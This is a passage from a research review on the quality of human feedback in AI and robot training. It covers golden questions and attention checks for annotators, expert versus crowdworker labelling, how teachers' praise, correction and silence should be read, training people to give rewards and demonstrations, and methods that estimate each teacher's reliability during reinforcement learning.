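Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that a good check needs an answer that is certain and the same format as the ordinary questions. Otherwise, a thoughtful annotator can fail because the answer is debatable, or an annotator can recognize the checks by their format and make an effort only on those. They select the pairs on which an existing reward model is most confident, and suggest having experts filter them.

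The researchers compared the two kinds of check with 90 annotators on the crowdwork platform Prolific. Each person saw nine pairs of responses and chose the safer one in each. Two of the nine pairs were checks. Half the annotators saw them as golden questions, and the other half saw the same two pairs with an added instruction. Annotators earned a bonus worth half their base pay if they got both checks right. The researchers then compared the two groups' accuracy on the other seven pairs.

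| Type of check | Accuracy of those who passed | Accuracy of those who failed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Both kinds of check separated better annotators from worse ones. The researchers conclude that golden questions work better, but the evidence is thin. With seven scored answers per person, the 4-point advantage has a standard error of at least 5 points. The instructed checks required a randomly chosen answer, so in one published example the annotator has to pick the more harmful response to pass.

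Many projects use only a few checks. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), a study of posts about well-being, put three instructed checks in each set of 30 posts and dropped anyone who failed two. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), on hate speech in German TikTok comments, required 80% on the checks in its qualification test and excluded an annotator who got two out of three. With three checks, an 80% cutoff requires a perfect score, and someone who passes each check 90% of the time would fail at least one 27% of the time.

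Another annotator in the TikTok study passed the checks but hardly agreed with anyone about whether comments were positive or negative, with an average kappa of 0.13 (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement). *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) also found low agreement among 468 crowdworkers who judged AI assistants' responses in a study with attention checks. The agreement between each worker and the average of the others was only 0.32 on a comparable scale, while OpenAI's o3, a language model, reached 0.58 with the human average. These checks catch people who aren't reading, but they can miss people who read every word and lack the knowledge or time to judge it.

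Language models have also made the checks easier to cheat. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), only 24% of crowdworkers passed a check designed to be simple and visible, while the language models Gemma3 and o3-mini both passed it. A worker who pastes every question into a chatbot may therefore look more attentive than an honest one. To prevent this, *Whose Assessment of Distress?* forbade AI use, blocked known browser agents and flagged participants who selected and copied the text. For the dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), annotators first did ten training tasks, and attention tests made up 9.4% of the training work. In the main phase, they had to explain 28% of their choices in writing, and the researchers removed people who repeatedly gave poor explanations or seemed to have used AI to write them.

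### Paying for care

A bonus encourages annotators to be careful, but they may do only enough to earn it. Liu and colleagues analyse a contract with a base payment and a bonus for passing the checks. If annotators' effort were fixed, the chance of a good annotator missing the bonus by bad luck would fall exponentially as the number of checks grew. But annotators who know that a long test is accurate can safely reduce their effort until their work is just above the pass mark. In their model, the chance of missing the bonus then falls only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of checks. Increasing the number of checks from 25 to 100 cuts that chance by a factor of about 2.4.

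One recommendation is to use a few tens of golden questions, or up to a hundred, partly because annotators can game a small set more easily. Paying annotators in proportion to the share of checks they answer correctly gets close to the ideal outcome with fewer checks, but gives the company less control over how much effort they make.

These results are theorems that assume annotators calculate what their effort is worth. The Prolific experiment does not test them, since it used two checks and offered everyone the same bonus. In *Real-World Summarization*, three quarters of participants failed the check, even though the researchers ran several pilots, filtered participants beforehand and paid a bonus for passing. After spending almost £800, the researchers concluded that crowdworkers are unsuitable for judgements of long texts that may be subjective.

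### Experts or crowdworkers

One response is to hire people with better qualifications. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons from over 6,400 annotators. Annotators needed a relevant degree to judge science and mathematics, experience as software engineers to judge code, and fluency to judge languages other than English. Three to five people judged each pair and briefly justified their choice.

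The paper reports a weighted kappa of 0.89, which is very high for this kind of work. But the team calculated it after keeping only the three answers that agreed best on each pair and discarding pairs where even those three were far apart. Five people answering at random would also look fairly consistent after this filtering, so the figure describes agreement in the cleaned dataset and can't be used to estimate a specialist's reliability.

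Reward models trained on the data scored about 10 percentage points higher than earlier ones on two benchmarks. The specialists' contribution to that gain is hard to isolate, because the dataset was also over four times the size of its predecessor and covered more kinds of task.

*Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) offered specialists in mathematics and 30 academic subjects $250 an hour, and still needed several pilot rounds to improve the instructions before annotators agreed well enough. The case for paying such rates has become stronger as models have improved. According to *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025), existing reward models often outperform non-expert raters, and in those cases only the best human annotations can improve them further. Screening matters less when candidates are alike. *REALM* (2026) found that accounting for each annotator's quality made no difference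 on a dataset whose raters all had similar training.

### Selecting for agreement also selects for opinion

The main objection to all these tests is that a candidate can disagree with the researchers without being wrong. On a screening test where a fifth of the questions are matters of opinion, a careful candidate might match the researchers' answers on 90% of the factual questions but, because her views differ, on only 10% of the opinion questions. She would score 74%. A second candidate shares the researchers' views and matches 90% of their answers when he pays attention, but he flips a coin on 40% of the questions. He would also score 74%. A 75% cutoff would reject both for apparently the same reason, and lowering it slightly would admit both.

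The InstructGPT researchers accept much of this. They write that they trained their models on their labelers' preferences, and also on their own because they wrote the labelers' instructions. They also write that the labelers do not represent everyone the models will affect. Freedman and colleagues warn that estimates of β could correlate with seniority, education or cultural background, so that a system would consult some groups less often, and they recommend auditing the estimates for bias. Golden questions reduce the problem by avoiding debatable items, but they do not remove it, because the reward model that picks them learned what counts as obvious from earlier annotators.

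One argument for testing teachers is that without a shared standard, nobody can distinguish an unusual opinion from a random click. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, points out that treating disagreement as poor quality assumes a *prescriptive* project, in which annotators apply someone else's rule. In a *descriptive* project, which collects people's own views, good annotation can include a lot of disagreement. The survey also found that about half the datasets reported no clear quality checks, so many projects have neither a standard nor a way to detect carelessness.

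I think the reply justifies testing, but only on questions that careful people with different values would answer the same way. The test can also include unscored disputed questions to record where candidates differ, but no accuracy test can settle whose views should then count.

Some careless work still gets past clear-cut questions, and catching it takes judgement. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a study of how different people rate AI-generated images, flagged raters who chose "not harmful" more than 35 times, because someone who clicked that answer throughout could pass the other checks. A person who sincerely finds few images harmful would trigger the same flag, so reviewers looked at each flagged rater's speed, consistency and comments. A thoughtful comment could be enough to keep a rater's data.

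## How people teach, and what training them changes

Two people with the same test score can teach very differently. Some mostly praise and others mostly correct. People also change their feedback as the learner improves, and one person's silence may mean approval while another's means disapproval. Hidden check questions can identify careless teachers, but they can't show which of these habits a careful teacher has. Most of the basic studies of these habits date from 2006 to 2017. In 2025 and 2026, researchers published work on whether training can make people better teachers.

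### Praise, correction and silence

Loftin, Peng and colleagues (*Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, 2015) had people train a cartoon dog to chase away rats. Every two seconds a rat appeared at one of twelve points around the screen, and the dog ran towards one of the four sides. The trainer could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing. The researchers sorted the sessions by whether the trainer responded to more than half of the correct actions and whether the trainer responded to more than half of the wrong ones.

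| Trainer's habit | Volunteers' sessions | Paid workers' sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly praise | 125 (55%) | 59 (11%) |
| Both praise and correction | 93 (41%) | 446 (86%) |
| Mostly correction | 6 (3%) | 4 (1%) |
| Seldom either | 3 (1%) | 10 (2%) |

It is unclear why the two groups differed so much. The volunteers came from a university and two dog-training communities, one of which favoured positive reinforcement. The paid workers, recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, earned a bonus if their learner reached 90% accuracy. Loftin and colleagues expected people to punish a dog less readily than a robot, a snake or an arrow, so they varied the picture of the learner shown to the paid workers. The picture made little difference, as trainers mostly praised in 14% of sessions with the dog and 9% to 12% with the others.

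These habits determine how a learner should interpret a teacher's silence. Suppose a teacher says nothing after 70% of correct actions and 20% of wrong ones. Silence is then 3.5 times as likely after a correct action, so a learner that gave an action an even chance of being correct should raise that to 78%. This is almost as much as it should after an explicit "right" from a teacher with a consistency (C) of 0.8. If the two rates were reversed, as they might be for a teacher who mostly praises, silence should lower the chance to 22%.

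These two teachers can have the same C and the same feedback frequency, L. When half the learner's actions are correct, both teachers respond to 55% of all actions, and both may be right every time they respond. L also changes as the learner improves. Once 90% of actions are correct, the first teacher responds to only 35% of all actions and the second to 75%. A drop in feedback may mean that the teacher is tired or only that there is less to correct.

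Loftin and colleagues add the teacher's mistakes to this calculation. In their model, a teacher misjudges an action with probability ε, stays silent with probability μ₊ after an action that seems correct, and stays silent with probability μ₋ after one that seems wrong. This gives

P(silence after a correct action) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

P(silence after a wrong action) = εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

If the 70% and 20% in the example are the rates of silence after actions the teacher judges correct and wrong, and the teacher misjudges 10% of actions, silence follows 65% of the actions that are actually correct and 25% of those that are wrong. The ratio between the two rates falls from 3.5 to 2.6.

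Advise, the method of Griffith and colleagues, ignores silence, which wastes information but does no harm. Misjudging the teacher's habit is worse, because a learner that mistakes a praiser for a corrector will treat every withheld reward as approval. Loftin and colleagues therefore built one learner that needs to know μ₊ and μ₋ in advance and another, I-SABL, that infers them. I-SABL uses situations where explicit feedback has already made the correct action fairly clear to check whether the teacher tends to stay silent after right actions or wrong ones. In their studies with people, both learners needed less feedback than methods that treat praise and punishment as numerical rewards.

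### Telling people what silence means

Another option is to tell teachers how the learner will interpret their silence. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues tried this in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015) with 26 volunteers, who watched recordings of Pac-Man and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. Pac-Man paused after each move to give them time. On average, they were silent 30% of the time.

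All the volunteers first judged two recordings without any instruction about silence. The researchers then told half of them that Pac-Man would treat silence as meaning it had made no mistake, and the other half that it would treat silence as meaning it could have done better. Everyone then judged the same recordings again, mirrored so that they would look new. A learner then used each person's judgements while it played 1,000 games, with Advise set to assume that C was 0.7.

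| Source of the judgements | Average score, one board | Average score, another board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| A program | 444 | 372 |
| People, no instruction about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means approval | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means disapproval | 459 | 410 |

Telling people that silence means approval removed much of the benefit of having a human teacher. Boredom is unlikely to explain this, because people given the opposite instruction repeated the same task and their judgements remained about as useful as before.

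People also taught better than the program, which the researchers had not expected. The program used one winning strategy and marked any other move as bad, while people accepted several ways of winning. A simulated teacher can therefore be worse than a human one even when it follows a perfect strategy.

Cederborg and colleagues also changed how the learner interpreted silence. Treating silence as approval worked best, even when the judgements came from people who had been told the opposite. This may be due more to the recordings than to the teachers. The recorded moves were better than random ones, and a learner that took every recorded move as good did significantly better than one that took every move as bad. The researchers accept this and call for tests in other tasks. Their confidence intervals are also too narrow to describe people in general, because they ran 30 learners for each teacher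 and counted each run as an independent result.

### Feedback that changes with the learner

People tend to praise more than they criticise, and to stop praising once the learner seems to have mastered the task. Cederborg and colleagues attribute both findings to a 2006 study by Isbell and colleagues. A learner that treats praise as reward will stop receiving it just as it starts behaving correctly, and may then begin to try other actions.

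In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) found that people's ratings depend on the learner's current policy. They argue that this is often sensible, because praising a mediocre action helps a beginner improve, and criticizing the same action later pushes it to improve further.

The mathematical counterpart is the *advantage* of an action:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

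The advantage of action a in state s is its value, Q(s, a), minus V(s), the average value of what the learner currently does in that state. Suppose a robot is learning to follow a person. Standing still is worth 0, following at a distance is worth 4 and following closely is worth 10. Early in training, the robot mostly stands still and averages 1, so following at a distance has an advantage of +3 and deserves praise. Later, it nearly always follows closely and averages 9, so following at a distance has an advantage of −5 and deserves criticism. Once the robot always follows closely, that action has an advantage of 0, which fits a trainer who has stopped commenting.

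A learner that assumes feedback has a fixed meaning will misjudge this trainer. If the trainer praises following at a distance ten times early on and criticises it ten times later, half of the judgements disagree with the best policy. C measured against that policy is therefore 0.5, the same as a coin flip, although every judgement was useful when the trainer gave it. Advise would count ten "right" labels and ten "wrong" ones, and so learn nothing about the action.

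MacGlashan and colleagues designed COACH, a learner that uses the person's feedback in place of the advantage. They proved that it converges to a local optimum, a policy that small changes can't improve, when feedback depends on the policy in this way. They also used it to teach several behaviours to a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. These included navigation and following, according to *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, a 2021 review. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extends the method to deep neural networks.

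However, some people do rate actions by a fixed standard, and a learner starts without information about which kind of teacher it has. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) analysed COACH with three kinds of feedback: reward, advantage, and judgements of whether an action fits the desired policy. They found that it can end up with a poor policy under each, including the kind it was designed for. They proposed a variant and proved that it converges in all three cases. When nobody has checked how a teacher gives feedback, a method that tolerates several kinds seems safer.

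### Encouragement and apparent learning

People sometimes give feedback for reasons other than judging the learner's last action. Loftin and colleagues mention earlier work in which people gave rewards in anticipation of good actions, which would lead the learner to credit whatever it had just done. According to Cederborg and colleagues, Thomaz and Breazeal found in 2008 that people also used the rating controls to encourage the learner. Adding a separate button for encouragement reduced this and improved learning. The teachers' skills hadn't changed, so some of their apparent unreliability came from having only one control for two purposes.

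People also adjust their teaching to the learning they think they see. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviews 20 studies in which people taught robots. In some, the robot learned nothing during the session, but scripted movements or a responsive gaze made it seem to learn. People still exaggerated their actions and changed their timing to help it. In another study, people who could not see what the robot had learned gave more redundant demonstrations. The authors call the review preliminary and did not search the literature systematically.

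Teachers' confidence may depend on the same visible cues. In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, the Mountain Car experiment described earlier, people who recommended actions rated their own accuracy higher than people who judged actions afterward. Their advice was in fact correct about twice as often, but they also thought the agent was better at following it, and the researchers connect the two ratings. Teachers can see an agent take a recommended action immediately, but they can't readily see it learn slowly from feedback on past actions. Confidence is therefore probably a poor basis for comparing teachers who use different kinds of feedback.

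### Training people to give rewards

Developers can adapt the learner to people's habits or try to change those habits. In *Training People to Reward Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025) tried to change them. They randomly divided 20 novices into a guided group and a control group of ten each. The novices taught a small robot arm two skills, reaching a point and reaching a line. For each skill, a screen showed eight combinations of a hand position and a movement, and the novice used a slider to give each one a reward. Eight was the minimum the robot's learning method needed, so it had no spare data to average out mistakes.

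For the first skill, the ideal reward was

−0.01 × (distance from the target² + length of the movement²)

with both lengths in millimetres. If the hand is 30 mm from the target and moves 40 mm, the reward is −25, whichever way it moves. Most people would expect a movement away from the target to cost more. But the robot's algorithm already takes account of later rewards, and a move in the wrong direction leads to positions with lower rewards. A teacher who also penalises the direction counts the same mistake twice. A novice can therefore understand the task perfectly and still give bad rewards.

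Both groups first taught each skill without help, then practised on the first skill in five stages, and finally taught both skills again without help. During practice, the guided group saw a second bar with the ideal reward. The first four stages each taught one regularity:

- positions equally far from the target get the same reward if the movements are equally long
- the direction of a movement doesn't matter
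- positions further from the target get less
- longer movements get less

In the fifth stage, the novices rated random combinations. The control group worked through the same stages without the second bar.

| Change in the guided group | First skill (practised) | Second skill (not practised) |
|---|---|---|
| Error in people's rewards | −83% | −64% |
| Error in the robot's path | −89% (p = 0.013) | −70% (p = 0.27) |

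The control group did not improve significantly on either skill, so practice without feedback apparently taught people very little.

The paper's summary presents the 70% as an improvement on the new skill, but it was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest, perhaps rightly, that the measure was insensitive, because several different paths to a line can earn the same total reward. Guidance of this kind requires a task whose ideal rewards someone already knows, and such a task doesn't need a human teacher, so the training is worth having only if it helps with other tasks. The experiment leaves that question open, because it shows that people gave better rewards on the new skill but does not show with any confidence that the robot performed better.

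The evidence that people gave better rewards is also somewhat weaker than it looks. For the first skill, Sun and colleagues report a p-value of about 10⁻¹³ from a Wilcoxon test. With ten people measured before and after, that test can't give a p-value below about 0.002, so they presumably counted all 80 rewards as separate observations. Chance is still an unlikely explanation, given the size of the improvement.

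Ten other people received similar training in showing the robot the right movement directly. For the first skill, their robots followed the ideal path more closely than the robots that had learned from rewards for up to 2.8 seconds, but less closely over longer periods. For the second skill, the robots that had been shown the movement did better only up to about 0.7 seconds.

### Learning to teach from the robot's questions

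A robot can also train its teacher through the demonstrations it requests. In *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (Hou, Hindriks and colleagues, 2025), 26 people used a joystick to show a simulated robot arm how to push a cube around an obstacle. The robot combined these demonstrations with reinforcement learning. For half the participants, it requested demonstrations from starting points close to the goal, then gradually further away. For the others, it used an existing method, EARLY, which requests demonstrations from starting points where the robot is most uncertain.

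After ten such requests, participants chose their own starting points for ten more demonstrations. Robots taught by the first group reached a median success rate of 90%, compared with 0% for the second group. On a new task with an extra obstacle, the medians were 45% and 0%.

Some of that gap reflects the learning algorithms rather than better teaching, because the researchers trained each group's robots with that group's own algorithm. In a separate test on the first task with one expert's demonstrations, the new algorithm reached 100% while EARLY reached about 40%. A fairer measure is how much each participant improved on their first attempt at teaching, made before the robot had asked anything. The median gain was 15 percentage points in the first group and zero in the second, a statistically significant difference. Even this comparison favours the new algorithm somewhat, since a weak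 learner may fail even if its teacher has improved.

The participants' accounts support the idea that they learned. In the first group, 54% said they had started choosing progressively harder situations. In the second, 38% said they had changed their strategy, often without understanding why the robot had asked about particular places. Easy-to-hard questions have the practical advantage that nobody needs to know the ideal feedback beforehand.

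### Training people to demonstrate

The largest effects of training teachers come from *Training Humans to Teach Robots* (Sun, Zhu and Howard, 2026), a study of imitation learning, not reinforcement learning. The robot copied recorded demonstrations and had no reward signal by which to detect poor ones. The results therefore don't show how much training would improve teachers' advice, ratings or comparisons.

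The researchers first had a program record demonstrations of grasping and inserting a peg in simulation. Every demonstration succeeded, and each robot learned from 30 of them. In one condition, the program did the task the same way from different starting positions. In the others, it varied the path, the angle of the gripper or the timing.

| What varied apart from the start | Robot's success at grasping | Robot's success at insertion |
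|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.5% | 62.5% |
| Path | 10% | 12.5% |
| Gripper angle | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Timing | 2.5% | 0% |

This is probably because 30 examples are enough to learn one way of doing the task, but not to learn and distinguish several. A developer who accepts every successful demonstration could end up with a robot that nearly always fails.

The team then trained people to be more uniform. Twenty novices wore a headset that displayed a virtual gripper over their fingers, and picked up real objects by hand. For ten novices, the headset also showed a corridor for the path, the correct grip and a speed bar during 90 practice demonstrations with a prism. The other ten practised equally often without these cues. Afterwards everyone recorded new demonstrations without cues, and the researchers trained a separate robot policy on each person's recordings.

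| Task | Robot's success, trained teachers | Robot's success, untrained teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Prism, before training | 14% | 17% |
| Prism, after | 75% | 15% |
| Cube, before training | 22% | 22% |
| Cube, after | 91% | 25% |
| Two objects into a bowl, after | 55% | 0% |
| Grasping past an obstacle, two months later | 48.5% | 24.5% |
| Five kinds of fruit, two months later | 84.6% | 45.6% |

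After training, the gap between the groups averaged 63 percentage points on the two blocks and was 55 points on the longer bowl task. Each group had only ten people, but the statistics show no overlap between them. On the prism and the cube, every trained participant's robot improved more than every untrained participant's, and on the bowl task every trained participant's robot scored higher than every untrained participant's. The untrained participants' demonstrations had all succeeded too, so checking for success would not have shown who needed training.

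The same people returned about two months later, without a refresher, and the trained group was still ahead on tasks that were new to everyone. The gaps were smaller, at 24 points for the obstacle and 39 for the fruit. People did not repeat the original tasks, so it is hard to say whether they had forgotten some of their training.

A polymath trainer can use broad experience to cover many situations and still demonstrate how to handle each one uniformly. In the obstacle task, participants recorded 30 demonstrations of passing on the left and 30 of passing on the right. The trained group's robots still used both routes, and succeeded more often on each.

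Ten more novices used a different system, ARCap, which warned them about speed, collisions and positions the robot couldn't reach. The warnings stayed on while they recorded the final demonstrations. Their robots succeeded 20% of the time with the prism, 27% with the cube and never with the bowl. Training beforehand worked much better than these live warnings, but the guidance also differed in content, so the comparison doesn't show that the timing was responsible.

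The trained group made 90 practice demonstrations that no robot learned from. An untrained person could use that time to give the robot more demonstrations. The robot always learned from 30 demonstrations per task or route, so the study doesn't show how well a robot would do with 120 from an untrained person. Training looks most worthwhile when the same person will teach many tasks. The training in the study also depended on experts, who designed the cues for one robot and one learning method.

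### Operators with different experience

There is little evidence on whether experienced operators need such training. In *I3L*, Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026) compared three people with varying experience of controlling robots remotely. Each supervised a robot arm as it hung mugs on a rack, and took over when it was about to fail. After every 25 attempts, the robot retrained on the corrections by imitation learning. Over three rounds, the cumulative share of time each operator spent in control fell from 16.1% to 11.8% for one, from 34.6% to 19.9% for another and from 16.4% to 14.7% for the third.

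These totals include the first round, so they understate the change. If all attempts lasted about the same time, the operators were in control for roughly 10%, 13% and 14% of the two later rounds. The operator who had at first intervened twice as much as the others was by then intervening about as much as they were.

Three people are enough to show that the method works for more than one operator, but not what experience contributes, because their differences could also come from temperament or luck. For example, a cautious operator takes over sooner than a relaxed one with the same skill. A study of experience would need several people at each level, as in the teacher-training experiments. Time in control is also an indirect measure of teaching, and it would be better to let each operator's robot work alone on the same set of mugs and compare the results.

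Experience may also matter less than the controls. *ROVE* (2026) reports that even highly skilled operators often hesitated or pulled back when they took over a humanoid robot with dexterous hands. A robot trained to copy their interventions directly did worse than one trained only on ordinary demonstrations. Ai and colleagues used the same copying method, and their robots succeeded in at least 92% of attempts on each of six real-world tasks. The robots and tasks differed, but so did the way operators took control. In I3L, the control arms follow the robot's movements, so they are already in the right position when the operator takes hold. In ROVE, the operator must first match the humanoid's posture with their own body.

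## Estimating reliability from right-or-wrong feedback during training

A learner with its own reward signal can assess its teachers while it trains by comparing each teacher's judgements with what it has learned about which actions lead to reward. This requires no test questions, and the assessment can change as a teacher tires or improves. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* builds a method of this kind on Advise, which assumes a single teacher whose consistency, C, is already known.

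### Advise with one teacher

Advise, the method of Griffith and colleagues, turns each action's net count of "right" labels into a weight and multiplies it by the learner's own probability of choosing that action. Suppose a teacher with C = 0.8 has given "left" three "right" labels and one "wrong" label, a net count of 2, and has not judged the other three moves. "Left" gets a weight of 0.8² = 0.64 and each of the others gets 0.2² = 0.04. If the learner would choose "left" 40% of the time and each other move 20%, applying the weights and rescaling the results to sum to 100% raises "left" to 91%.

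Multiplying is the right way to combine two sources of evidence if their errors are independent. The labels affect which action the learner picks but are not used to compute its Q-values, so the learner can eventually use the task's reward to correct for a bad teacher, as long as it keeps trying the actions that the teacher rejects.

C is the only number Advise uses to describe the teacher, and it doesn't depend on the size of the task. When Griffith and colleagues enlarged Frogger to 33,360 states and kept all settings the same, Advise still helped. Three rival methods made almost no difference because their settings needed retuning for the larger game.

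Griffith and colleagues also tested learners that assumed the wrong value of C. The teacher was right 80% of the time and labelled half the actions. A learner that assumed 0.55 did about as well as one with no teacher. A learner that assumed 1.0 learned faster than one that assumed the correct 0.8, in both Pac-Man and Frogger. Griffith and colleagues don't expect this to hold in general. They warn that overestimating C can lead to a poor policy, especially when feedback is rare, and name estimating C during learning as the next step.

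### Three teachers who disagree

With several teachers, Advise multiplies their weights. The odds that an action is right are the chance that it is right divided by the chance that it is wrong. Each "right" from a teacher multiplies these odds by C/(1 − C), and each "wrong" divides them by the same number.

Suppose the odds start out even. One teacher approves an action and two disapprove.

| Teacher's true C | Judgement | Effect on the odds | Effect if the learner assumes C = 0.8 |
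|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Right | × 9 | × 4 |
| 0.6 | Wrong | × 0.67 | × 0.25 |
| 0.2 | Wrong | × 4 | × 0.25 |
| All three | | × 24 | × 0.25 |

Odds of 24 to 1 mean a 96% chance that the action is right. If the learner treats all three teachers as equally good, the odds are 1 to 4, a 20% chance, because two votes outweigh one.

The teacher with C = 0.2 accounts for much of the difference. Someone who is wrong 80% of the time is as informative as someone who is right 80% of the time, once the learner knows to reverse the answers. Each label from a teacher with C = 0.5 multiplies the odds by 1, so no number of these labels changes the odds. Labels from teachers just above 0.5 change them very little. On average, about ten labels from a teacher at 0.6 move the odds as far as one label from a teacher at 0.8.

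A learner that treats all feedback as correct gets none of this benefit. In the simulations of *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (2019), learning from right/wrong feedback alone succeeded at every error rate below 50% and failed at 50% and above. Above 50%, the feedback was informative again, but the learner had no way to detect that it should be reversed.

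Reversal works this well only because there are two possible answers. If a reliably wrong teacher instead advises one of seven actions, the learner can rule out that action but still has six to choose from.

### Estimating C and the best action together

The learner isn't given the best action in each state, so it can't find a teacher's C by counting correct labels. It could work out the best actions from the labels if it had each teacher's C, but it isn't given that either. The 2021 method therefore uses expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating the best actions and estimating each teacher's C. It treats whether an action is the best one in its state as a *hidden variable*, a fact that affects the labels but that the learner can't observe.

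For a given teacher, state and action, the learner starts with C = 0.5 and repeats the following:

- **Estimate the hidden variable.** Using the current C, the teacher's labels and its own policy, the learner calculates P₁, the chance that the action is best. P₀ is the chance that it is not.
- **Estimate C.** The learner counts each "right" as correct with probability P₁ and each "wrong" as correct with probability P₀:

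C(s, a) = (P₁ × number of "right" labels + P₀ × number of "wrong" labels) / number of labels

Suppose the learner's own policy gives an action a 70% chance, and a teacher has labeled it right three times and wrong once. No other action in that state has labels.

| Round | Chance that the action is best | Estimate of C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.67 |
| 3 | 91% | 0.70 |
| After many rounds | 94% | 0.72 |

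The two estimates reinforce each other. The learner already favoured the action, so the teacher who approved it seemed fairly reliable, and the learner then gave that approval more weight.

This gives a separate estimate for every state and action. To get one figure per teacher, the learner keeps a running average over the situations it encounters:

C ← C + α(C(s, a) − C)

The step size α depends on how much evidence supports the new estimate compared with the old average. The method measures that evidence by multiplying the number of labels in the state by the total size of the learner's Q-values there. It also discounts older evidence by 2% at each update, so α never shrinks to zero. If all the estimates carried equal weight, α would settle at about 0.02, and the average would mostly reflect the last hundred or so updates. A teacher who becomes careless will therefore lose influence, but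 not immediately.

Finally, the learner multiplies together the weights from all the teachers, each with its own C, and then multiplies the result by its own policy.

### The Pac-Man experiment

The researchers tested this on Pac-Man in a 5×5 grid. Winning earns 500 points, being caught loses 500, each pellet earns 10 and each step loses 1. The eight simulated teachers had C values spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.9, and each labelled 20% of the learner's actions. Averaged over 200 runs of 2,000 games, all eight estimates converged to the true values. The learner that estimated C outperformed the one that fixed C at 0.8 for every teacher, and it collected more reward than a learner without teachers.

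Tests with one teacher at a time confirmed the arithmetic above. Teachers were more useful the further their reliability was from 0.5, and a teacher with a reliability of 0.2 helped about as much as one with 0.8.

When the learner instead assumed C = 0.8 for a teacher with a different C, performance suffered severely. The harm grows as labels accumulate. If a teacher with C = 0.2 labels the best action "right" twice and "wrong" eight times, the net count is −6, and a learner that assumes 0.8 divides the odds of that action by 4⁶, or 4,096. Even a learner that was 99.9% sure of the action from its own experience would then be only about 20% sure.

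The experiment shows that the method estimates teachers' reliability correctly when its assumptions hold. The simulated teachers erred independently, at a constant rate and equally often in every state, as the method assumes. The estimates were also averaged over 200 runs, which could hide individual runs that went wrong, and a developer with human teachers usually gets only one run.

*Online Feature Selection for Activity Recognition Using Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Feedback* (Yamagata, Santos-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019) tested an earlier version of the method with teachers whose error rates nobody had set. It used recordings of ten people wearing a wristband. The learner had to decide when the wristband should use low-power calculations to recognise an activity and when it should use more battery on better ones. The two teachers were programs that recognised the activity from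 infrared sensors or cameras. With their feedback, the learner improved faster and reached a higher level than with no feedback. This comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from estimating the teachers' reliability.

### When the learner misjudges its teachers

The method uses the learner's own policy to judge the teachers, and that policy is poor early in training. Suppose the learner in the example above gives the action a 30% chance of being best instead of 70%. With the same labels from the teacher, three "rights" and one "wrong", the estimate of C now settles at 0.28 and the chance that the action is best falls to 6%. If the action is the best one, the learner has misjudged both the action and the teacher, and each error reinforces the other.

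With a single label the result is even more extreme. If a teacher approves an action, repeating the two steps drives C towards 0 when the learner gives that action less than a 50% chance and towards 1 when it gives more, so the teacher's estimated reliability depends on whether the learner already agreed.

Weighting the estimates by the size of the Q-values reduces this problem. The Q-values start at zero, so states where the learner has no experience barely affect the average. But a large Q-value is not necessarily accurate, and the researchers acknowledge that the weighting works only if the Q-values start at or near zero. It would fail in the table-cleaning task of Cruz and colleagues, where the Q-values start as random numbers.

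The estimates also depend on how much the learner is set to explore, which has nothing to do with the teachers. The method treats the learner's probability of *choosing* an action as the probability that the action is best. If two actions have values of 10 and 9, the learner chooses the better one 66% of the time at the exploration setting in the Pac-Man experiment. With much less exploration, it would choose that action nearly every time, and the method would treat the action as almost certainly the best, even though the values were the same.

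*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) addresses the extreme estimates by having the learner start as if it had already seen 90 correct and 10 incorrect labels from every teacher, so one odd label barely changes its estimate of C. The learner also keeps a range of plausible values for C instead of a single number.

The drawback is that the learner is slow to recognise a bad teacher. For one simulated teacher, with a C of 0.3, the learner's estimate would stay above 0.5 for the first 200 labels even if it could mark every label correctly. During that time, it would follow judgements that it should reverse. A developer who has tested the teachers could set better starting values. For example, a teacher who got 40 out of 50 test questions right could start with 40 correct and 10 incorrect labels.

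In Pac-Man, this version did well whether the teacher's true C was 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 or 0.2, while a learner that always assumed 0.8 did poorly when the assumption was wrong. The best result, however, came from assuming 0.8 when that was the true value. Estimating C can therefore work less well than knowing it from the start, so a good test beforehand can still be worthwhile.

Erskine and colleagues also simulated insulin dosing for three virtual patients with type 1 diabetes. Five teachers, with C from 0.3 to 0.9, judged randomly chosen decisions. Compared with learning alone, learning with the teachers raised the share of time that blood glucose stayed in the target range, measured over all of training, from 37% to 50% for the child, from 46% to 70% for the adolescent and from 61% to 80% for the adult. As with the wristband, this comparison shows the value of having teachers, not of estimating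 their reliability.

### Learning without a task reward

The task's reward also helps identify reliable teachers when their labels conflict. If five teachers say "right" and three say "wrong", either group could be the reliable one, and the reward shows whose labels match the actions that work.

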